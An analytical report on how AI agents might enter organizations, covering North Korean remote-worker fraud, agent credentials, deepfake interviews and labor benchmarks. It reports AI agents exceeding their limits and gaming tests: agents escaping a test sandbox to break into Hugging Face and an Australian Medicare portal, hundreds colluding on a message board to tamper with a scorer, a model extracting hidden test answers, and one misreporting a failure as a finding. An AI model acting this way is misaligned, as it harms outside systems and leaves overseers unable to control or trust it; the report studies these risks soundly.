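Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* reports that an administrator headed the cell, overseeing an administrative manager, team leads and up to 22 operatives. Each operative managed one to four personas. The team leads set priorities, ruled out certain targets and pushed for volume. The cell avoided cybersecurity jobs, where colleagues might have become suspicious. Nisos has high confidence that the North Korean state sponsored the cell, and moderate confidence that some members worked from Taraksan, a sparsely populated area of North Korea.

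Operatives used AI to write résumés that matched job descriptions and to help with interviews. Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* describes how some displayed ChatGPT's answers transparently over the video call, so that they could read while seeming to look at the interviewer. They also practiced their accents with training apps. Operatives vouched for one another, each using one of his personas to confirm a colleague's invented employment, and some personas served as references and emergency contacts for several candidates. An employer who checked two references could have been speaking to two members of the same cell.

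The cell called its American facilitators "natives". It recruited them through Reddit, Discord and adult webcam sites, often looking for people short of money. The natives attended interviews, completed onboarding, looked after the laptops and took drug tests, for which the usual payment was $300. When a native also acted as the employee while an operative did the work, the two probably split the salary equally.

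That is a far larger share than Christina Chapman's fees, which came to about one percent of the wages her customers earned. The two schemes may have differed in other ways, but it makes sense that a person willing to appear as the employee would charge more than one who only provides an address and keeps a laptop. If so, convincing synthetic video could save a fraudster a good deal of money, though the fraudster would still have to pay for the cheaper physical help.

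Operatives sometimes acted as the employee and did the job themselves. Others dealt with the employer but passed the work to a subcontractor, whom the cell called a "bidder". Rubrik reports that these subcontractors are in India, the Philippines and Nigeria. One chief executive already knew something was wrong when Nisos told him that his employee was North Korean. The employee had vanished, and a developer in India was demanding $10,000 in back pay for building an entire app.

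The Nisos records end in September 2025, so they can't show whether better AI has since replaced some of these people. A newer investigation suggests that at least one cell still wants humans for interviews. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a group in the Chinese cities of Shenyang and Dalian. The researcher had talked their way into the group's internal chat. The group's developers do the technical work, while its "callers", chosen for their good English, attend interviews and client meetings.

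One new caller, known as Jasmine, had no technical skills and had never been interviewed for anything. Within days the group had booked her to speak to a client's chief executive. ChatGPT had written her persona's biography and a timed five-minute introduction for her to deliver. If the group could get software to handle such calls reliably and cheaply, it would have little reason to train a beginner. This is one independent researcher's account of one group, but it is consistent with the FBI's July 2026 alert, which warned that the workers are increasingly likely to use human proxies in interviews.

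### From 166,893 applications to 76 offers

Nisos (2026), the press release that accompanied the firm's June report, gives these totals for December 2024 to September 2025:

| | Whole cell | Per operative | Per job offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 166,893 | 7,586 | about 2,200 |
| Interviews | 21,645 | 984 | about 285 |
| Job offers | 76 | 3.5 | 1 |

The application and offer counts are minimums that also appear in the report's public summary. The interview count, "more than 21,645", comes from the press release and is not in the summary, but it agrees with the 13 percent interview rate that Nisos gives elsewhere. Nisos also says that 0.35 percent of applications led to an offer, but that figure is offers divided by interviews. Dividing offers by applications gives about 0.05 percent.

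The written applications did fairly well, leading to roughly one interview for every eight submitted, but each offer took 285 interviews. Some of those were presumably second or third rounds with the same company, so employers rejected fewer than 284 candidates for each one they accepted. Even so, almost all the applications that led to an interview ended without a job. Rubrik also recounts that the cell would celebrate a member's "dream job" and then, days later, report that he had lost it.

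Nine months contain about 195 working days, so the average operative would have sent 39 applications and had five interviews per working day. That is possible for someone who does little else, especially if natives take some of the calls. The figures for the leaderboard's top performer are harder to believe. That operative had 26,688 applications and 5,781 interviews, which is about 30 interviews per working day, or one every 16 minutes in an eight-hour day. Either several people were working under one name, or the cell counted things like automated coding tests and brief screening calls as interviews. The other 21 operatives averaged just under four interviews a day.

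The dates are also uncertain. Rubrik says that Nisos watched the cell submit 160,000 applications between June and September alone. If the interviews were also concentrated in those months, each operative would have had about 11 a day, so Nisos' own longer period is more plausible. The general pattern holds despite large errors. Even if only a third of the recorded interviews were real conversations, the cell needed about 95 of them for each offer.

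### What automated interviews would change

If an interview took an hour, including preparation, each offer would have taken 285 hours of interviewing, about seven full working weeks, and the average operative would have spent five hours of every working day on interviews. The cell sent nearly eight applications for each interview, so applying would have taken longer than interviewing only if each application took more than about eight minutes. With résumé generators and shared dashboards, each probably took less, so interviews were probably the most time-consuming part of getting hired.

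The best evidence in the Nisos study that agents will take over is that the operatives spent most of their time on a step that consists entirely of talk. If software could do that talking, and also the work that the cell now gives to bidders, one person might manage as many personas as the whole cell did. The cell's poor results with AI-assisted humans don't settle whether software could get through a live interview on its own.

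The scheme could already pay for itself without that help. Nisos saw salaries of about $55,000 to $230,000. A $100,000 job that lasted a month would bring in about $8,300, or $29 for each hour of interviewing, before the cell paid any natives or bidders. That is a good return on labor for a government that keeps most of its workers' wages. So North Korea has no pressing need to automate the interviews, though automating them would let it run many more.

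More successful interviews would in turn require more Americans to host laptops. If a cell like this one won ten times as many offers, and every employer sent a laptop, facilitators would have to house 760 machines. Chapman had more than 90 in her house when agents searched it, so eight or nine operations of that size would be enough. But the FBI found an average of fewer than five devices per home in its Texas raids in September 2026. At that rate the cell would need about 160 homes, each with an occupant who might talk to the police. Nisos says hundreds of potential laptop farms already operate in the United States, though it doesn't explain how it reached that figure.

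Arrests can therefore still disrupt a scheme that automates its interviews. The Justice Department announced charges against 14 people when it announced the Texas raids (Reddy, 2026, *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms*). If one fraudster with a set of agents replaced the 22 operatives, a human would still be running the fraud, and police could pursue the same kinds of helpers.

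The same facts give fraudsters a reason to automate as much as they can. Joseph's carelessness exposed his whole cell, and the unpaid developer in India alerted an employer. Software would not log into a personal account out of habit or contact an employer over unpaid wages. But OpenAI points out that the fraudsters who used its models at each step also exposed themselves more, because the company could follow their work from one step to the next and share what it learned with other companies and the authorities. Replacing operatives with AI would remove some people who might give the scheme away, but it would let the model's provider see more of the scheme unless the fraudster ran his own copy of a model.

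## The case that agents will get inside because organizations install them

The cell that Nisos studied sent about 2,200 applications for each job offer it received, but a company that wants an AI agent to work in its systems just gives the agent an account. Forty percent of the IT and security staff surveyed for *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) said an agent's login takes three days of engineering work or less.

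Employers who look for agents among their job applicants may therefore miss the ones they install themselves. Nearly all the elaborate parts of the North Korean scheme, from the persona to the laptop farm, hide who is doing the work and where. An agent that the organization installs doesn't need this cover. The organization also has a reason to give it broad access, since it can't answer questions about customers without opening the customer database. If the agent later turns out to be dangerous, because of a flaw in its training or manipulation by an outsider, it will already have the access that a fraudster works hard to get.

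This argument doesn't require agents to want anything. It requires only that organizations install them faster than they learn to keep track of them.

### How many organizations run agents and how many can list them

Large companies are installing agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. The survey defined agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. At organizations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 percent of respondents said agents had gone beyond experiments and pilots in at least one part of the business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22 percent.

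These figures probably understate how many organizations have given agents access, because an agent in a pilot project may also have a real password. When Baron asked a broader question in January 2026, only 18 percent of the 228 respondents said they used no agents. In 56 percent of cases, agents worked with the organization's internal applications.

Far fewer organizations can say which agents they have. In a survey of 285 IT and security professionals in autumn 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that promotes good security practice, found that 21 percent of organizations kept a real-time registry of their agents. Only 28 percent could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or a system everywhere the agents operated. In a similar survey of 418 professionals in January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 68 percent were highly confident they could see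 their agents, yet 82 percent had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year. Only 21 percent had a formal process for retiring agents, which suggests some agents keep their credentials after their work has ended.

The percentages may be unreliable. The Alliance also ran Baron's survey, and a company that sells products for controlling agents paid for each of the three surveys and helped write the questions. The Alliance doesn't explain how it recruited respondents, and people whose organizations use agents may have been more likely to answer. Wording also makes a large difference. In Baron's survey, 69 percent agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's actions back to whoever or whatever started them, which is hard to reconcile with the 28 percent in the earlier survey. It is safer to conclude that most of these organizations run agents and few have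 a complete list of them than to rely on any one figure.

### How a declared agent gets access

An agent, like an employee, needs credentials because company systems refuse requests they can't match to an account. The company can let the agent use an employee's login, put it on a service account, or give it its own identity. The choice may not matter much until something goes wrong, such as when an agent in an accounts department changes a supplier's bank details and the next payment goes to a thief.

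If the agent was using the login of an accountant called Maria, the log names Maria as the person who changed the details. The agent could do anything Maria's login allowed, including things unrelated to its task. Investigators would need some other record, such as the agent's own activity history, to establish that the agent made the change. Among Baron's respondents, 31 percent said that agents in their organization worked under a human user's identity.

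A service account belongs to a program or a department rather than to a person, and several agents and older scripts may share it. The log would show only the account's name. Investigators could tell that software had changed the bank details, but not which program did it or at whose request, and it would be unclear who was responsible. Forty-three percent of the organizations used shared accounts of this kind.

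If the agent had its own identity, the log would show which actions were the agent's. The company could shut it off without locking Maria out, and could apply least privilege, giving the agent only the access its current task needs. Investigators would still need a record of who had instructed the agent. About 36 percent of respondents said they gave agents dedicated identities, and 52 percent said they used workload identities, which identify a running application. A workload identity works much like a dedicated identity if the application runs one agent, but if it runs twenty, the effect is closer to a shared account. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because many organizations use several of these arrangements at once.

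A separate identity doesn't guarantee narrow access, though. Only 18 percent of respondents said an agent's own permissions typically determined what it could reach, while 23 percent said the permissions of the person making the request did. Almost three quarters agreed that agents often receive more access than they need.

Companies also disagree about who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. Baron found that 28 percent of respondents hold security or IT responsible, 25 percent the developers, 18 percent the business or product owner, and only 6 percent the user who started the task. Another 15 percent didn't know. In the example, Maria's name would be in the log, but her company would be more likely to blame security or IT than her.

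Baron's summary states that 68 percent of organizations cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. That slightly overstates the finding, because the figure includes all those that could not do so *very* clearly, and some of them can presumably do it fairly well. Governments share the general concern. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published guidance on adopting agents carefully, as A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) reports. The risks mentioned in *CISA, Partners Offer Agentic AI Adoption Guidance* include gaps in accountability and privilege escalation, in which an account gains powers that nobody meant it to have.

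### What METR found inside four AI companies

AI companies have given agents a great deal of their own engineering work, so these companies are a good place to see what installed agents do with their access. METR judged that agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small rogue deployments. To reach that judgment, it studied the companies' safeguards, past incidents, information from the companies about how they used agents, and results from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure.

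According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR therefore concluded that they could not hide a sizable rogue deployment if the company actively investigated, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

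That conclusion is less reassuring for an ordinary employer, because it depends on somebody investigating, and a company that doesn't know an agent exists has no reason to investigate it. The danger to such a company could be harder to notice, but it could also be smaller, because its agents may be less capable than the ones METR examined and would usually have access to less computing power.

METR also looked for signs of what the agents were trying to achieve. When they faced hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR found no clear evidence of lasting hidden aims, and it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

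METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, and METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. But the list includes only incidents that people noticed, which makes that conclusion more likely. METR took 18 cases from its own tests and 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. It says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

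### The break-ins at Hugging Face and an Australian Medicare portal

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went much further than the small rogue deployments METR had thought plausible that winter. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with some of their safeguards switched off (OpenAI, 2026). The agents were supposed to work in an isolated environment where they could install software packages but not browse the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in the package system and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, because they inferred it might hold the answers to the test.

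Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarizes what METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research learned from about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. About 1,200 agents had been using an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others were looking for the answers to particular tasks, or for credentials and computing infrastructure to share. OpenAI had initially described the motive as finding the solutions, but on either account the agents were trying to do well on a test.

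The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence that they had altered the public models or datasets. It had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials, bring in outside forensic specialists and have staff work around the clock, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI deactivated the prototype and tightened its infrastructure, which slowed its research somewhat. Neither company's account includes a monetary estimate of the damage.

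An OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government system in June, but nobody had noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents that the government tabled in parliament. The agent, which had been assigned to research medical spending, tried and failed to get unpublished data from one health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

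OpenAI's security team documented the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On September 10, 83 days after the break-in, it emailed the Australian agency responsible at an address for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the data was not particularly sensitive, but he was concerned that the agent had broken in although "it wasn't asked to".

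In both cases OpenAI had given the agents a task and a place to work, and the agents went beyond their limits. But neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had installed the agents, which were outside hackers to them. The incidents are therefore better evidence that an organization can lose control of its own agents than that agents will misuse their employer's files. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) addresses the second risk more directly, reporting that 53 percent of organizations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. Another security vendor paid for that survey, and the figure could include minor violations, such as an agent opening a single folder it wasn't meant to.

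### An installed agent compared with a fraudulent worker

| | Fraudulent remote worker | Declared agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An invented or borrowed human identity | The organization knows it is an AI, but the log may show an employee's name |
| Vetting | Interviews, references and document checks, which the worker tries to deceive | The developer's tests of the model, plus any approval the organization requires |
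| Motive | Wages, and in some cases extortion or theft | The assigned task, sometimes pursued past its limits |
| Speed | The pace of a person or a small team | Thousands of actions within days |
| Number of copies | One to four personas per operative in the cell Nisos studied | About 1,200 agents on one message board in July |
| Legal liability | Courts can imprison the worker and the facilitators | Unsettled, but it can fall only on people and companies |

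Vetting could work better for agents than for people, because a developer can test a model before anyone runs a copy of it, while an employer has to judge each applicant separately. But copies of a model also share its faults. Joseph's carelessness exposed his cell, but his 21 colleagues did not all make the same mistake that week. In July, hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours of one agent finding a way to get data out.

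The large number of copies also explains much of the speed. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports more than 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13. That is about 25 actions for each of the 700 agents, which a person could manage in a day. A human gang of 700 would have been very hard to recruit and keep quiet, but OpenAI's test had already supplied the agents.

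Motive affects which warning signs are useful. A North Korean worker has to get paid, so investigators can follow the wages to a facilitator's bank account. An agent leaves no payment trail, and because it starts with a legitimate task, much of what it does looks normal. An outsider can also give it a harmful goal later. In Baron's survey, 81 percent agreed that someone could manipulate an agent's instructions to make it reveal passwords or other credentials. The suspected North Korean hackers whom Google described in November had already abused their victims' AI coding assistants without getting anyone hired.

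The law is clearer about human fraudsters than about AI agents. Christina Chapman went to prison, but no court can imprison an agent, and the people who ran it may not have intended any harm. Hugging Face reported the July break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In Australia, it is unclear whether the portal breach broke any law. The government has accepted an inquiry's recommendations, which include possible changes to the criminal law, and plans to create a regulator that could fine AI companies, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

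### Agents that genuine staff and contractors bring in

Someone who expects agents to get in by deception can reply that a real employee may secretly let an agent do her job. Her employer then has an undeclared agent working for it, even though all her documents are genuine.

A contractor could do the same on a larger scale, just as staffing firms supplied many of the workers in the Chapman case. A firm that promises a client three programmers could send one programmer and two agents working under colleagues' names. Because the colleagues would be real people, checking that they exist would not reveal the agents.

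The best available evidence that staff bring in agents by themselves is the Cloud Security Alliance's finding that 82 percent of organizations had discovered agents they hadn't known about. About half of the respondents said such agents tended to appear in internal automation or scripting, 40 percent named workflows that developers had created, and 40 percent named purchased online software with built-in automation. In that last case, a supplier can introduce an agent without any employee deciding to. Even when a developer sets up an agent without the security team's knowledge, the developer's manager may have approved it or even asked for it. The survey gives no figure for employees who pass off an agent's work as their own.

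Companies make that kind of deception harder to notice when they let approved agents use employees' logins. If Maria runs an agent under her login, the log shows her name whether her employer told her to run it or she is doing so secretly. Activity that looks automated wouldn't be suspicious either in a department where agents are allowed.

This reply saves only part of the original argument. The agent no longer needs a facilitator to collect a laptop or give a fingerprint, because the employee does those things under her own identity. But a person still chooses the job and collects the pay, as in the schemes that people run. She also has a reason to check the agent's work, since she could lose her job over it, but she may not check closely. For example, the programmer whose agent contributed to Gastown under his name didn't know it had done so.

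## Whether software alone can win a remote job and keep it

An agent hired under a false human identity would have to write the application, pass the interviews and do the work for months without human help, whereas an employee who secretly hands her work to an agent has already won the job herself. People who expect agents to get hired this way assume AI can produce text, video and work that satisfy a remote employer. The evidence supports this assumption well for written applications. Live interviews are harder to judge because most of the reported cases involve a person in some way. Agents' results on paid work have improved so fast that figures from the start of 2026 are badly out of date.

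### Applications and hiring tests

Losowsky received more than 400 applications within 12 hours of advertising an engineering job, according to his account in The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026). Suspect applicants explained why they wanted the job in nearly the same four sentences, each summarizing part of the advertisement or the organization's "About" page. A few left the words "ChatGPT says" in their answers. One claimed to have worked closely with journalists on data dashboards while employed by a trucking company, and another claimed to have built The Markup's website. Losowsky took the advertisement off three job sites in less than a day.

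People may have pasted these answers in by hand, though they can't have read them very carefully. The facilitators of the North Korean scheme seem to have automated more of the process. Okta, which sells login and identity-checking software, tracked which online services they signed into. According to Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams*, some of these services fill in application forms and follow each application's progress. Others test a résumé against the filtering software employers use and revise it until it scores better. The facilitators also used services that record a practice interview by webcam and critique the candidate's lighting and conversation.

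Okta could see only the facilitators' logins, so it inferred how they used each service from what the service offers. For example, it suspects that they posted fake vacancies on recruiters' platforms to study genuine applicants' cover letters and learn which ones the filters favor.

General-purpose agents can now do much of this without a specialized service. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in 2026, lists filling out online forms among the tedious tasks the model can take over.

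Many employers also test applicants before they interview anyone. Several earlier studies had found that models do well on coding tests. In *You Are Rejected!*, Fu and Shi (2025) instead gave 12 models, including GPT-5-chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a personality questionnaire for software engineers. The models rated their agreement with statements such as "I am good at following procedures" from 1 to 9. Fu and Shi compared the ratings with reference answers representing what the company wanted.

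Fu and Shi compared each model's ratings with those of a reference candidate using two main measures. The root mean squared error is roughly the distance between a typical rating and the reference, with extra weight on large misses. The correlation measures whether a model gave its highest agreement ratings to the same statements as the reference candidate, and 1 is a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an error of 1.59 and a correlation of 0.78. The other models had errors between 2.1 and 2.8 and correlations between 0.16 and 0.53. Fu and Shi conclude that all 12 models failed.

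The models mostly went wrong by agreeing too much. The reference candidate gives a 9 to keeping promises and finishing before the deadline, but only a 3 to "I long for success" and to being ready to make important decisions at any time. The company apparently wanted someone dependable and not too ambitious, while the models described someone good at everything.

This is weak evidence that a hiring test would stop an agent. Fu and Shi measured distance from the reference answers, not whether a company would reject the applicant. An applicant who marked 6 for each of the first 78 statements would have an error of about 1.9 on them, lower than 11 of the 12 models had on the questionnaire. Many keen human applicants would presumably do badly too, but the human answers came from only two volunteers. Each model also answered only once, and a fraudster could tell a model to be more modest.

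Two of the study's other findings may matter more to employers. The models' answers closely resembled one another, with most correlations above 0.7, so a company that received dozens of these answers might notice the similarity, much as Losowsky noticed the four sentences. When Fu and Shi asked nine models to act as hiring managers, none rejected any candidate.

### What a deepfake interview involves

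"Deepfake interview" covers several techniques, which differ greatly in how much a person still has to do. With live face replacement, a person sits at the camera and answers the questions. Software finds the face in each frame and draws another over it, matching the expression and the angle of the head. It makes mistakes when it loses track of the real face, for example when a hand passes in front, the head turns to the side or the light changes suddenly. Hair and glasses are also difficult.

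Voice conversion changes how a speaker's voice sounds but keeps the words and timing. The software needs a short stretch of speech before it can output the altered version, so the audio lags slightly. Unless the video is delayed by the same amount, the speaker's lips and voice will be out of sync.

Software generates a fully synthetic avatar's face and voice from text, without live video of anyone. A person can type the text, but if a language model writes it, nobody has to attend the interview. The system then has to recognize the question, judge when the interviewer has finished speaking, compose an answer, turn it into speech and move the lips to match. Each step can add delay, and if the interviewer interrupts, several steps may be disrupted at once.

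These delays are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), for instance, announces an optional mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster. A pause is also weak evidence that a candidate is software, because human candidates stop to think and video calls lag.

### Who was actually in the interview

Reports of AI in interviews can mean that a person used AI to disguise their face, that a person read out answers written by AI, or that no person was there. Only the last would show that software can do interviews alone, and it has the least evidence.

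The oldest evidence is for faked faces. In June 2022 the FBI warned of complaints about people who used deepfakes and stolen personal information to apply for remote technical jobs. Interviewers had noticed lip movements that didn't match the speech, and coughs and sneezes that they could hear but not see. The coughs and sneezes suggest that a person was speaking behind the fake video, since software generating the speech would be unlikely to produce them.

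Fake faces later became easy to make. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found in 2025 that someone with no experience of image manipulation could create a fake candidate in as little as 70 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Recruiters are using AI avatars to run interviews*. The result was supposedly good enough to pass a video interview, but this was a judgment about its quality and doesn't show how many employers it had fooled. The 70 minutes also covers only the preparation, and whoever used the fake face would still have had to answer the interview questions. Okta mentions recordings of real interviews in which suspected North Korean personas used live deepfake video.

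A candidate can read out AI-written answers with her own face and voice, as Joseph seems to have done with Nisos, so checking the video for manipulation would reveal nothing. Most of the large numbers quoted about AI in hiring seem to concern this behavior, and they come largely from companies that sell hiring tools or advice. The Next Web cites a report by Greenhouse, which makes recruitment software, in which 91 percent of US hiring managers had encountered or suspected AI-generated answers in online interviews. That figure would include managers who had only suspected a single candidate.

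The Next Web also cites an analysis of 19,368 live interviews that flagged 38.5 percent of candidates for AI-assisted behavior. The number who used AI can't be determined without knowing how often the method flags people who didn't, and it might flag well-rehearsed candidates. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, projects that one in four candidate profiles worldwide will be fake by 2028, but that forecast combines AI-generated profiles and invented work histories with deepfake interviews. None of these figures measures how often an interviewer has talked to software that no person was operating.

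A few cases from 2026 may involve interviews without a person. Semafor's *AI avatars enter the job interview* (2026) reports that Lana Kersanava, a recruiter in Sydney, met three candidates who appeared as avatars with their own faces and voices. She found the picture very realistic, but the overly polished answers bothered her more. After about five minutes, she ended the interview and disqualified the candidate.

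All three candidates were non-native speakers applying for English-speaking jobs, and seem to have used the avatars to hide this. It isn't clear whether they typed or spoke their answers or left a language model to respond, but in each case a real person had applied and presumably meant to do the job. The Next Web takes Kersanava's quick detection as a sign that current avatars don't fool attentive interviewers, but her three cases don't show how many avatars got past her or anyone else, because she could only count the ones she noticed.

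There is one report of software getting through an interview apparently without a person operating it, although the interview was also automated. In *The looming AI arms race in hiring*, Makelainen recounts how he and colleagues at a large telecommunications company connected a "digital human", an animated figure with a synthetic voice, to a leading platform for automated video interviews. The platform did not detect the substitution and scored the digital human in line with human candidates.

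The essay doesn't give the number of interviews or the scores. It was written in the time of GPT-3, an early language model, and suggests that someone could connect such a model to answer unscripted questions, so the answers in the experiment may have been prepared in advance. The result is probably better evidence about the platform than about the candidate, especially as Makelainen says some of these systems rate a candidate's English as good when the answers are in German. Vendors also discourage hiring managers from watching the recordings. At a company that follows this advice, software could reach the second round before any human had looked at it.

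Software could get hired somewhere without interviewing well. The people in the cell that Nisos studied needed about 285 interviews for each job offer, even with AI's help, so an agent that failed more than 99 percent of its interviews could match them if it could attend enough of them cheaply. Kersanava's three rejections are consistent with avatars succeeding that often. However, The Next Web reports that Google, McKinsey and Cisco have brought back compulsory in-person interviews, which software can't attend by itself.

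### Paid projects and long software tasks

The best-known test of AI on paid remote work is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in October 2025 in a paper of the same name. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including product designs, animations, floor plans, data analysis and web apps. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

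According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less. The average price was about $633. Three evaluators judge each project by majority vote, with 94.4 percent agreement.

When the index appeared, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November, ahead of Opus 5.5 at about 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra at about 20.8 percent. Within 13 months, the best agents went from failing nearly every project to completing about two in five.

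The rate may be higher still for the work that impostors usually do. Much of the index is visual and audio work, whereas the North Korean operatives Anthropic studied mostly built websites and apps. Agents also seem affordable. In the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety set Fable 5's budget at $150 per project, less than a quarter of the average price the human professionals charged.

But the index leaves out much of what an employee does. Scale Labs excluded projects that required direct contact with a client or a long period of evaluation. Every project starts with a written brief and all the necessary files and ends when the agent hands in its work, so the agent never has to hold a conversation.

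Some of the bad work also looked good at first. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was untextured and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to see whether AI could replace its human evaluators. The judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans accepted 6.25 percent. An employer who uses software to review a remote worker's output could likewise keep paying for work that a careful manager would send back.

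METR uses a different measure for software, including in its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure, the "50%-task-completion time horizon", which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon refers to human working time, so a model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours.

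In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported in March that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor two and a half months earlier. That is close to the 13.5 hours METR had projected for OpenAI's models by April on deliberately aggressive assumptions. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because models could by then do nearly all the tasks in the test.

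Cheating then made the measurements harder to interpret. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol, released that summer, depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to exploit the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An employee who did this with a company's software tests would hand in code that passed every check but might not work, and her manager could take weeks to find out.

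METR published its next update on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

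A time horizon for programming is a poor predictor of how an agent would do in another remote job. The Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on the Remote Labor Index and found that models did not do worse on projects that took people longer. The models could finish digital art or coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at tasks that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music.

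### What a job adds to a series of tasks

Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't show that an agent can hold a job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them, including the Remote Labor Index, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and found the tasks too well-defined and self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the management scholar Ethan Mollick judges Anthropic's new model nearly as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but he excludes dealing with other people and most actual jobs.

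A job requires memory. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at a time, known as its context window. Agents have commonly handled longer work by repeatedly summarizing what came before, and each summary can lose a detail such as why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI introduced a way for GPT-6 Astra to keep notes from one context window to the next and search its earlier messages when the notes leave something out. This should help with programming projects that last for days. An agent posing as an employee would also have to remember what it told colleagues months earlier about its supposed family.

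Each meeting would risk exposing the persona. A video call every workday for three months adds up to about 60 calls, with colleagues who gradually get to know how the employee talks. If they had a 2 percent chance of noticing something wrong in each call, the chance that they would notice at least once would be about 70 percent. An agent could keep its camera off, as some North Korean workers try to do, but it would have to explain why.

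Managers also make unclear requests, which agents still handle worse than clearly defined ones. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research group, regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They judged the output by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or asked for changes.

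The mistakes were often errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22 percent of its runs could not produce an answer, and it then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style. It could already make basic charts well enough that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. Hong repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and none of the six met the standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

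This comes fairly close to a field trial, because the tasks and standards were those of a real workplace. But the agents weren't on the staff, and they didn't have to keep up the work for months or deal with colleagues who expected to know them. The agents may also have been held to a higher standard than an impostor would be. Human employees get work sent back too, and the companies that unknowingly paid for Claude's code in 2025 apparently found it good enough.

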